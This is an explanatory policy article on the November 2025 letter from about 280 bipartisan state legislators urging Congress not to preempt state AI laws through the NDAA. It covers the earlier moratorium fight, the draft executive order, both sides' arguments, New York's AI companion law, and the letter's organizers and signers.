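# The November 2025 State Legislators' Letter Against Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

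## What was Congress considering when the legislators wrote?

On November 24, 2025, 280 state legislators from both parties sent a letter to the US Congress. As MLex reported in *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025), they asked Congress to keep language overriding state laws on artificial intelligence out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Republican leaders in the House were trying to add such language but had not published a draft.

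### Preemption and the state laws at stake

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service (the nonpartisan research staff of Congress), describes two routes to it. Congress can write an explicit preemption clause into a statute, or a court can infer from how a statute works that Congress meant to displace state law. The disputes of 2025 were about explicit clauses.

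Such a clause can take different forms. A moratorium bars states from enforcing or passing certain laws for a set period, and Congress need not supply any rules of its own. A federal standard replaces the differing state rules with one national set, so companies keep some duties, though perhaps lighter ones. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. The California Attorney General, writing to Congress about the same defense bill, wanted any federal AI law to take this last form. The choice mattered because, as MeriTalk noted, there were no federal regulations on the development and deployment of AI. A moratorium alone would therefore have suspended state rules without replacing them.

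In the 2025 sessions, legislators in all 50 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C., introduced bills on AI, and 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) figures reported by MeriTalk. Chelsea Canada of the NCSL put the number of bills at roughly 1,000, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The site lists Colorado, Texas, Utah and California as the states with the most ambitious new laws.

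These totals probably overstate how much new law AI companies faced that year. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The State of State AI*, counted only bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found 210 in 42 states, and legislatures passed 20. Much of the gap presumably comes from measures on other matters, such as how state agencies buy and use AI. But a moratorium could also have reached older laws, and Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, puts the number enacted over the previous several years in the hundreds.

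### The first attempt: the reconciliation bill

Congress had already fought over preemption once in 2025. In the spring, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into the reconciliation bill, the tax and spending package that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a protest letter from civil rights and consumer groups, identifies the provision as Section 43201(c) of the text the Energy and Commerce Committee approved on May 14. The House then passed the moratorium, The Markup (2025) reported.

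A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern spending and revenue, and a plain ban on state regulation does not obviously qualify. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, took charge of the Senate version. The committee's June 5 text, described in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, tied a ten-year moratorium to $500 million of new funding for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), through which the federal government pays states to extend internet access. According to Broadband Breakfast, in *Scalise* (2025), the link gave states a reason to comply and helped the provision get past the budget rule.

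The sponsors and Democrats disagreed about how much money a state could lose. The sponsors said that a state that regulated AI companies heavily would only have forgone its share of the new $500 million. Democrats said the wording would also have let the Commerce Department claw back part of the $42.45 billion already in the program. Reuters later described an initial version of the measure as barring states that regulated AI from the $42 billion program altogether. The threat to broadband grants worried both Republicans and Democrats, Axios (2025) reported, and some Republicans also thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping.

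According to PBS, a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Some 260 state legislators had sent their own letter opposing it in June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the provision would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the deal collapsed during the "vote-a-rama", the series of rapid votes on amendments that precedes Senate passage of a budget bill, and Blackburn then joined two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and a fellow Republican, Susan Collins, in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, with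 Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

Opponents of preemption cited that tally constantly in November. The vote shows that the moratorium could not survive in that bill, but it is much weaker evidence that 99 senators rejected preemption in principle. Tillis cast the only vote against removal, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. The Markup's more modest explanation seems right: Democrats were united, the Republican majority was slim, and a handful of Republican dissenters was enough to defeat the moratorium.

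### Why the defense bill, and how a new provision gets into it

Supporters of preemption now needed another bill. The NDAA sets policy for the Defense Department and authorizes its spending, although separate appropriations bills provide the money. Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites this regularity as one reason members often use the NDAA to carry legislation that belongs to committees other than Armed Services. The act has plenty of room for such legislation, since the one for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages. Late in the talks on the 2026 bill, members were still arguing about in vitro fertilization, a housing package and limits on American investment in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing*.

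Once an unrelated provision is in the final text of a must-pass bill like the NDAA, a member who dislikes it can usually defeat it only by voting against the whole bill. In a letter sent in the week of November 17, which MeriTalk quotes, Senators Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, urged their party colleagues to oppose any version of the NDAA that contained an AI moratorium.

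Both chambers had already passed their own versions, the House on September 10 and the Senate on October 9. Neither version contained AI preemption, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy nonprofit that later published the legislators' letter. Preemption could still end up in the final bill, because the House and Senate must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president, and the people who negotiate that text can add to it.

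The traditional method is a conference committee, a panel of members from both chambers that writes a compromise and returns it to each chamber for a vote without amendments. House and Senate rules forbid the panel to add matter that neither chamber sent to it. Such provisions still appear often enough to have a nickname, "airdropped", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Restricting the Content of Conference Reports* (2017). In the House, however, the Rules Committee can propose a special rule that waives objections to the compromise, and in the Senate 60 votes can waive the restriction, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* (2019).

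Congress can also agree on a bill without a conference. Committee leaders and their staffs bargain informally, and one chamber then adopts the result as an amendment to a bill that the other has already passed. According to Rybicki (2015), in *Amendments Between the Houses*, some limits on conference agreements do not apply to such amendments, and a chamber may use one to bring up what is in effect a new proposal. In the Senate, the majority leader can call up a House amendment without debate on whether to consider it, and can temporarily block rival amendments by filling every available slot with the leader's own motions.

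The 2026 defense bill took this second route, as those for 2022, 2023 and 2025 had. The leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated the text and released it on December 8 as a House amendment to an unrelated Senate bill, the Congressional Research Service reports in *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Opponents of an AI provision therefore had their best chance to stop it in the weeks before the release, and they had to persuade a fairly small group of party and committee leaders. The minority party also had some power, because ending debate in the Senate can take 60 votes. Markey and Warren told their colleagues that Democrats had direct control over whether the moratorium became law.

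### November 17 to 21, 2025

The second attempt became public on Monday, November 17, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, that House Republican leaders were considering AI preemption language for the NDAA. Quinlan describes the language as a renewed ban on the enforcement of state AI laws. That day, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the idea a poison pill. Lawmakers were due to settle the bill by the end of the week.

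President Trump endorsed the effort on Truth Social on the evening of November 18. He wanted one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, and wrote, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

By Wednesday, November 19, reporters had also obtained a draft executive order with the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The six-page draft singled out laws in California and Colorado, according to FedScoop's *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption*. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) sets out its main instructions:

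- The attorney general would have 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set conditions on the states' remaining BEAD money, and other agencies would review their own grants to states.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
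- The Federal Trade Commission would issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models.
- White House officials, among them David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, would draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that preempts state law.

The broadband condition put pressure on states again, as Cruz had tried to do in June, this time through money they expected to have left over after paying for their networks. Broadband Breakfast puts that sum at $21 billion.

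Such an order could do much less than a statute. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order and that the question belongs to Congress. Axios made the same point. The administration could sue, attach conditions to grants and pressure agencies, but only Congress could override state laws outright, and the NDAA was the last realistic chance to do so that year.

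Talks on such a clause were evidently under way. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters on November 19 that the language under negotiation should leave states "some role" while recognizing the importance of interstate commerce. A day later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named Sacks and Scalise as the leaders of the effort, citing people familiar with the discussions.

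On Friday, November 21, two sources told Reuters that the White House had put the draft order on hold (*White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws*, 2025). The White House did not comment. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*, cited reports that officials were holding the order back while Congress debated the NDAA. The order was still on hold when the legislators sent their letter on Monday, November 24, so the NDAA was the immediate threat. Trump signed an order on the subject on December 11, as Arroyo recounts in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025).

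### A proposal without a text

No one had published the NDAA language when the legislators wrote. MacKenzie's release for ARI complained that neither a text nor any overview of its scope or length was public. ARI was campaigning against the measure and had reason to stress this, but reporters who had no stake in the matter found the same. Quinlan wrote on November 19 that the details had not come out, and on December 4 Broadband Breakfast still could not tell what the text would have been.

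The clues that emerged are inconsistent. Scalise's remarks, as Quinlan relays them, suggest a moratorium on enforcement, while Trump asked for a federal standard. Thune spoke of leaving the states a role, and Bloomberg's sources expected the provision to preempt only some state laws, mainly the emerging rules in New York and California. The negotiators themselves may well not have settled on one version. Opponents could not know how long a ban would last, whether it would apply to laws already in force, whether it would spare laws on child safety, or whether broadband money would again depend on compliance. Many of them assumed it would be close to the summer's ten-year moratorium, which was a reasonable guess.

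Opponents responded by objecting to preemption in any form. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning House Democrats, opposed any NDAA language that would "preempt or impose a moratorium on" state AI laws. The state legislators likewise opposed any federal policy that would stop states from making and enforcing their own AI rules (Coyne, 2025, *WV lawmakers sign national letter opposing federal preemption over AI regulation*).

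## What did the letter argue, and how did supporters of preemption answer?

The November letter was largely a revision of the state legislators' June letter against the ten-year moratorium, which is quoted in the announcement *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. A "10-year freeze" that would "cut short democratic discussion" became a "blanket prohibition" that would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate", and "over the next decade" became "in the years ahead". Reusing the text made sense, since no one had published the NDAA language. But as a result, the legislators were mostly arguing against the summer's proposal, and some of their points apply less well to other forms of preemption.

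The House had passed the broadest version of that proposal, which would have barred enforcement of any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", meaning software that makes or guides decisions about people.

The legislators began with what they hear from constituents. They wrote that young people face new risks online, that scammers increasingly use AI against the elderly, and that workers and creators have new problems in an economy shaped by AI, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, ARI's press release on the letter. The passage contains no figures or cases, so it has some value as a report of constituents' concerns but is weak evidence of how common the harms are.

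Nathan Leamer gave the industry's most direct reply. He runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by the AI industry. In BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, Leamer argues that existing laws on fraud and product liability can deal with harms from AI. He would let companies move fast and leave the courts to address problems later. This works fairly well for scams, because fraud is a crime whether or not the scammer uses a synthetic voice. But many state AI laws aim to prevent injuries that a court can compensate but not undo, and his argument is poor in those cases.

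Supporters of preemption also had a democratic reply to the legislators' complaint about statehouse debate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a fact sheet supporting the summer's moratorium, argued that every American deserves a voice in shaping AI and that no single state should set the rules for the whole country. This argument has some force, because a company that sells one model nationwide may well build it to the strictest state's rules, and people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislature. But it hardly applies to a state's rules on how its own agencies use AI.

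### The laws already on the books

The legislators also argued that a ban would undo existing protections. MeriTalk quotes them as listing laws that improve transparency for consumers, guide government procurement, protect patients, and support artists and creators.

The American Innovators Network, an industry group that advocates for startups, denied that a pause would do this. Its undated fact sheet, *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, seems to come from the Senate debate of mid-2025. The group said a pause would freeze only laws that had not yet taken effect, and only those that directly control the architecture, design or training of AI models. It said states could still enforce rules on how companies behave, such as age verification.

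The clause the House passed contains neither limit. The Senate's later versions exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology. But the lawyer Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, reads even the amended moratorium as covering essentially any law that singled AI out. The network was defending a milder measure than the one Congress had considered, and the legislators were right to think laws in force were at risk.

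It was less clear how many laws the moratorium would have paused. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota state representative, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it would clearly have paused his state's laws on election deepfakes and revenge porn. He thought it might also have paused the privacy law he had written, which regulates the "profiling" of consumers without using the words "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who led work on privacy there, doubted that the moratorium would cover privacy laws.

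The legislators' list includes procurement, even though a state that sets terms for its own software purchases is regulating itself. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the near-final draft of the summer's bill was an attempt to preempt state rules for the public sector. The framework that the White House sent to Congress in 2026 would not have preempted those rules.

### Speed, experiment and the cost of 50 regimes

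The legislators called states "laboratories of democracy" and argued that, because AI changes quickly, states "may be better positioned than Congress or federal agencies to respond in real time". The legislative record supports this claim. TechCrunch reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had introduced 67 bills to the House Science Committee since 2015, and only one had become law. State legislatures adopted far more laws than that in 2025 alone.

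Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, thought the state laws were poor and complained that they "keep popping up" from people who may lack technical expertise. Other supporters of preemption worried more about the combined effect of the laws than about their quality. The American Innovators Network argued that the cost of complying with even one state's law can keep a startup out of a market, while a large company has hundreds or thousands of lawyers to do the work. At a conference co-hosted by IAPP, Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, called the patchwork of state privacy laws "manageable" because the laws share concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would be as consistent. He was most concerned about differing state rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

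Opponents disputed how large the burden was:

- The TechCrunch report cites a study in which 69 percent of the year's state AI laws put no requirements on AI developers at all.
- The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders pointed out that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules. They suspected that the companies' real aim was to avoid accountability.
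- Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who sponsored a frontier safety bill, told Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) that state legislators had worked together to make their laws somewhat uniform. He agreed that a patchwork would be a bad outcome in the long run.

Bullock's judgment seems about right. He found that state laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers, so fears of overregulation were speculative. He also accepted that premature rules can lock an industry into a bad path, which is a reason to act early. The predicted burden was becoming easier to test, since Tech Brew expected 17 new state measures to take effect on New Year's Day.

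The history of electricity regulation supports the laboratory argument better than the legislators' slogan does. Bullock describes how authority over electricity took decades to divide. Cities regulated power companies first, and states began taking over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress assigned interstate transmission and wholesale sales to a federal agency. No one could have worked out that division of authority in the 1880s, before long-distance transmission existed. Bullock argues that if Congress bars states from regulating AI, no one will learn which state rules help and which get in the way.

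### China and "Woke AI"

President Trump made a broader case in his November 18 post. The Washington Examiner's *Trump bemoans 'woke AI' in urging 'one federal standard' for technology* (2025) reported that he credited investment in AI with making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and warned that state overregulation threatened this growth. He accused some states of trying to embed "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI models. "Remember Black George Washington?" he asked, apparently referring to the historically inaccurate pictures that Google's image generator produced in 2024. He said a single standard could protect children and prevent censorship. Without one, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

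Most supporters of preemption, including Vlasto and the Senate Commerce Committee, made the China argument. Unlike the cost argument, it gives a reason to hurry. But neither Trump nor Vlasto named a state law that had slowed an American developer. If Bullock is right about the laws then in force, the threat had to come from future laws, such as those California and New York were preparing.

The ideology complaint is harder to assess because its targets were vague. In December, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accused states such as California and Colorado of considering requirements to censor outputs and insert left-wing ideology, but it named no bill. The most likely target is Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination by automated systems and had not yet taken effect. Even if the complaint is fair,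 it supports preempting only a few laws, and not those that deal with hospital patients or telephone scams.

### Waiting for Congress

The legislators also cited Congress's record in objecting to broad preemption "until Congress acts", as quoted by Spiegelstuff (2025), a blog that reproduced a news report on the letter. They wrote that Congress had gone years without comprehensive action on privacy or the harms of social media, so broad preemption would set back progress and weaken existing protections. The White House could cite one recent exception, the Take It Down Act, a law against deepfake exploitation that Trump signed in May 2025, but that law is narrow and the legislators had complained about the lack of comprehensive ones.

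The legislators were open to some federal law. They welcomed Congress's interest in AI and offered to collaborate on "thoughtful national policy". But Coyne reported that they opposed any federal bar on state rules, so they can only have meant federal law that leaves states free to go further, as floor preemption would. That offer is narrower than it sounds, and it would do little for a company that wants one set of rules nationwide.

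The American Innovators Network answered that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework, and that several federal agencies were already building oversight tools. Bullock thinks Congress would have less reason to legislate if it preempted state laws first. Industry wants to be rid of those laws, so accepting preemption is the main thing opponents of preemption can offer in exchange for federal safeguards.

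The industry's campaign gave the legislators some reason for suspicion. On the day they sent their letter, Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign for a "uniform national approach", with advertisements and a plan for 10,000 calls to congressional offices that week, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report. Yet Leamer confirmed to TechCrunch that his group would support preemption without any new federal consumer protections for AI. Bores, whom the super PAC had chosen as its first target in the 2026 elections, told Tech Brew that the effort was "not a push for a federal standard" but an attempt to stop states from doing anything. Leamer's position supports his claim about this group, but it doesn't show what the negotiators in Congress wanted.

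A moratorium without federal regulation might also have failed in court. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, points to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. The American Innovators Network, however, was confident that Congress's power over interstate commerce was enough to support a moratorium.

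### Would the arguments hold against a narrower draft?

By the time the legislators wrote, some proposals in Washington already went beyond simply banning state AI laws. Sources told Axios on November 20 that a flurry of proposals, all still in flux, ranged from language mirroring California's major new AI law to a limited form of preemption (*Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*, 2025). Tech Brew relayed a Politico report that Republican leaders might combine preemption with rules on children's online safety. TechCrunch's source said the talks had focused on narrowing the provision, potentially to let states keep authority over children's safety and transparency. *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, reported that some proposals would have replaced state efforts with a narrow set of federal standards.

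"Narrow" can describe how little Congress would require of companies or how little state law it would displace. A bill that required little and displaced a great deal would be close to a moratorium. Bullock proposes matching the scope of preemption to the scope of the federal rules. If Congress adopted transparency duties and whistleblower protections for frontier developers, it would preempt state laws on those two subjects, including the corresponding parts of California's SB 53, and leave other state laws in place. Congress limited preemption in this way even when it deregulated the airlines in 1978. It preempted state laws on their "rates, routes, or services", and states went on regulating matters such as liability for damaged luggage.

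A draft of that kind would most weaken the legislators' point about Congress's inaction, because Congress would be acting. They would have to show that the federal rules were too weak, which they could do only with the bill's text in hand. Their warning about existing laws would also cover fewer laws, since a transparency rule for frontier developers, with preemption limited to the same subject, would leave state laws on procurement, patients and artists in place. Their complaint about statehouse debate would be weaker too, because debate would end only on that subject. The harms that constituents report would remain a reason for states to act, and states could still act on most of them.

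The argument from speed holds up best. States could no longer respond to new problems in any field Congress preempted, and amending a federal statute is slow. Bullock doubts that even a three-year limit on preemption would be short enough, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a detailed draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would have overridden some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that, in exchange, frontier developers would have had to disclose information about their models, obtain a form of third-party audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The objection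 that preemption would replace state law with nothing therefore did not apply to this draft.

### A worked example: New York's law on AI companions

New York's law on AI companions had been in force for 19 days when the legislators sent their letter. It covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalized conversation, according to Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Operators have two main duties:

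- They must tell users clearly that they are not communicating with a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues.
- They must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. This duty is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*.

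The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Under the clause the House passed in May, New York would have kept the law but could not have enforced it for ten years. The later exemption for generally applicable laws would probably not have covered it, because the law applies only to AI companions. Companies could have kept the notices and crisis referrals voluntarily. If a company dropped them and a user died, the family might still have sued under ordinary product liability law, the remedy Leamer prefers.

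New York forbids an operator to offer an AI companion unless it "contains a protocol" for suicidal users. Under the pause as the American Innovators Network described it, this law would have survived because it was already in effect. A similar law with a later start date might not have, because a company could call the protocol requirement a rule about design.

The effect of a narrow federal standard would have depended almost entirely on its preemption clause. If Congress had set transparency rules for frontier developers and preempted only state laws on the same subject, nothing would have changed for New York's companion users. Bullock also discusses a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, which pairs federal transparency rules with three years of preemption in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Depending on the definitions,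 New York's notice requirement might count as a disclosure mandate and its crisis protocol as a mental health rule. The federal law could then have blocked both requirements without replacing them. Bullock considers the mental health category far too broad.

Negotiators were reportedly discussing an exemption for child safety, but New York's law protects users of every age. A court might have had to decide whether it counted as a child safety law, or whether the state could enforce it only for minors. A federal floor would have avoided this question by letting states keep stricter rules. For example, if Congress had required a single notice at the start of a conversation, New York could have kept its reminder every three hours.

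## Who signed the letter, and who organized it?

The signers were 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states, according to MacKenzie's release for ARI. They total 280, the number MLex gave on the morning the letter came out and Coyne gave two days later. But the release's headline now has 290, and its first sentence has "over 290".

ARI does not explain the difference. Most likely, more legislators signed after the release, and ARI updated the headline and the opening but not the party breakdown. The page's web address still contains the number 280, which suggests that the original headline did too. The difference hardly affects the party figures. If ten late signers had all belonged to one party, Republicans would make up about 36 or 39 percent of the total, depending on the party, compared with 37 percent of the original 280.

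Most press counts are consistent with a list that started at 280 signers and grew. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports "over 270" signers, MeriTalk reports more than 280, and Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation* reports "nearly 300". Werner's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Reject Nationwide Preemption of AI Laws* (2025) is the outlier, with more than 300 signers from all 50 states, while ARI counts 43 states. Werner may have taken the 50-state figure from the legislators' June letter, which had signers from every state. ARI's figure is better because ARI published the list of names.

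ARI says the legislators sent the letter on Monday, November 24, while the news agency UPI described it as dated Tuesday. MLex posted it at 14:58 GMT on Monday (9:58 a.m. in Washington), so it was public before Tuesday. UPI may have confused it with a letter against an AI moratorium that, as JURIST reported, state attorneys general signed on Tuesday.

The 280 signers held just under 4 percent of the country's 7,386 state legislative seats, as counted by MultiState, a government affairs firm. Legislators who didn't sign did not necessarily support preemption, since Scalise's plan had been public for only a week and many of them probably never saw the letter. The letter shows that preemption had opponents in both parties and in most states, but not how common that opposition was among state legislators.

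### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Eric Gastfriend, its executive director, founded the group in late 2023, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson is a former congressman who also served as under secretary of the Army and acting under secretary of defense, so he presumably knew the defense bill well. Gastfriend previously ran a digital health startup, according to ARI's *Team* page.

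The group says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or foreign sources, and that its donors have no say in how it operates. It names three organizations among its supporters (Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and Inclusive Abundance Action) and a few individuals, including both founders, but does not say how much each gave. *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), records a grant of $3 million over two years, made as part of the funder's work on potential risks from advanced AI.

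Some of this money comes from technology fortunes. Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) notes that ARI has reported funding from philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook. These philanthropies are not companies that sell AI models, but their funding does mean that the letter had professional, well-financed help. The industry's side had much more to spend. Leading the Future's $10 million campaign alone cost more than three times the Open Philanthropy grant.

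Carson also co-founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safeguards and has ties to three political action committees, of which one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one is bipartisan. The AI company Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The donation is not evidence that an AI company paid for the letter, because it went to Public First Action and not to ARI. But it is relevant to who funds each side, since Carson leads ARI, which refuses corporate money, and co-founded a group that accepts it.

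ARI published the letter and directed readers to NoAILawBan.org, a live tracker of lawmakers and "thought leaders" who had spoken out against the proposal. JURIST reported that Gastfriend predicted "broad-based opposition" to preemption from across the political spectrum. The letter supports that prediction, though ARI helped produce the letter.

ARI probably also recruited the signers, though this is a little less certain because in its release ARI calls them a "bipartisan coalition" and does not name an organizer. The text was a revision of the June letter, which ARI had coordinated, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. ARI also assembled a later letter in June 2026, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

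Other groups helped organize the first letter, in June. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, a Transparency Coalition announcement, lists the coalition among the organizers, along with ARI, Encode, Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction. ARI's November release mentions none of the other four. They may have helped with the second letter too, but their work in June is not enough evidence to credit them with it.

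ARI's position was also more flexible than the letter's blanket opposition. In June, Carson said there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The two positions did not conflict over the NDAA proposal, which had no published framework, but they could conflict over a bill that included one.

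### The change since June

The legislators sent their earlier letter on June 3, 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, while the ten-year moratorium was before the Senate. Its lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican who chairs a panel on AI in the South Carolina House, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader in the South Dakota Senate. President Trump had praised Guffey in May for advocating for the Take It Down Act.

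The table compares the two letters. The percentages in the last two rows are approximate because they use party totals from just before the 2024 elections, taken from Ballotpedia's *54.85% of state legislators are Republican, 44.22% Democratic* (2024).

| | June 3, 2025 | November 24, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 260 | 280 |
| Republicans | 130 (50%) | 103 (37%) |
| Democrats | 129 (50%) | 176 (63%) |
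| Independents | 1 | 1 |
| States | 50 | 43 |
| Signers as a share of all Republican state legislators | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Signers as a share of all Democratic state legislators | 3.9% | 5.4% |

The Republican share fell because 27 fewer Republicans and 47 more Democrats signed than in June. Legislators from the two parties had been almost equally likely to sign then, but by November Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to sign.

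President Trump's post of November 18, six days before the letter, is an obvious explanation for the fall in the Republican share. A Republican who signed after that was publicly opposing something the president had just asked for by name, which probably deterred some people. But we can't establish this from the numbers, and there are at least two other possible reasons for the fall.

One possible explanation is recruitment. The June letter's split of 130 to 129 is so even that the organizers probably aimed for it. Later that month, Pluribus News reported, ARI hosted a virtual press conference with eight Republican legislators, including Guffey and Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had spent five years at Google. Guffey said that if the moratorium passed, his first plan was to pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court". ARI was clearly trying to put Republicans forward. The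 organizers had much less time in November and may have taken whoever signed first.

The Republican share may also have fallen in November 2025 because many of the signers change from letter to letter. Only 51 of the June 2025 signers, about a fifth, also signed the June 2026 letter, according to StateScoop. If turnover was similarly high in November, the Republican share could have fallen without any legislator changing position. The June 2026 letter also counts against a lasting Republican retreat, because 98 of its 203 signers, or 48 percent, were Republicans, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

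Comparing the names on the two 2025 letters would show how many of the 130 Republicans signed again, but not why the others didn't. They may have refused, been busy or never been asked. The November figures do show that more than 100 Republican legislators were willing to oppose the president's request in public.

### What the signers said

Four of the signers were from West Virginia. Senator Patricia Rucker and Delegates Bill Ridenour and Margitta Mazzocchi were Republicans, and Delegate Kayla Young was a Democrat. Coyne interviewed Rucker and Young.

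Rucker first objected that the federal government was taking over a matter that belonged to the states, which she thought unacceptable. She had also written to protest the summer's moratorium, and told Coyne that "not much has changed" since then. She was also suspicious of the industry. She said "big-money interests" were behind the push, and worried that they were counting on the average citizen not to pay attention to a defense bill.

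Young was blunter about the president, saying Trump "has all the billionaires in his pocket on this." She said the people behind preemption wanted to do as they liked, often with public money, and without safety provisions. But she also said that none of the concerns about the industry were partisan, and pointed to bipartisan AI bills around the country. Rucker said the pushback from both parties gave her hope. The two disagreed about many things, presumably including Trump, but largely agreed on who would benefit from preemption.

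In Ohio, the signers included Representative Thad Claggett, a Republican who chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee. He signed because he believed people will use AI to commit crimes against Ohioans and the legislature needs to prepare the courts to deal with those crimes. State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025) reports that he agreed with Trump about having one system for "some of the stuff", at least in a "macro-philosophical sense", but was not prepared to leave Ohioans unprotected in the meantime.

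Claggett's committee was reviewing about 15 AI measures at the time. One, backed by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, would have barred local governments and state agencies from restricting the use of computing resources such as AI. A legislature that objects to federal preemption may therefore still consider limiting what its own cities can do, and Claggett's support for the letter did not mean he wanted more regulation at every level of government.

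Representative Christine Cockley, an Ohio Democrat, called AI a national concern "with energy and water prices soaring", which seems to refer to data centers. The letter's main list of harms does not include energy or water prices. Cockley also said federal legislation would create problems for Ohio's localities. State Affairs also names four Republican signers from Ohio: Representatives Rodney Creech, Johnathan Newman and David Thomas, and Senator Jane Timken.

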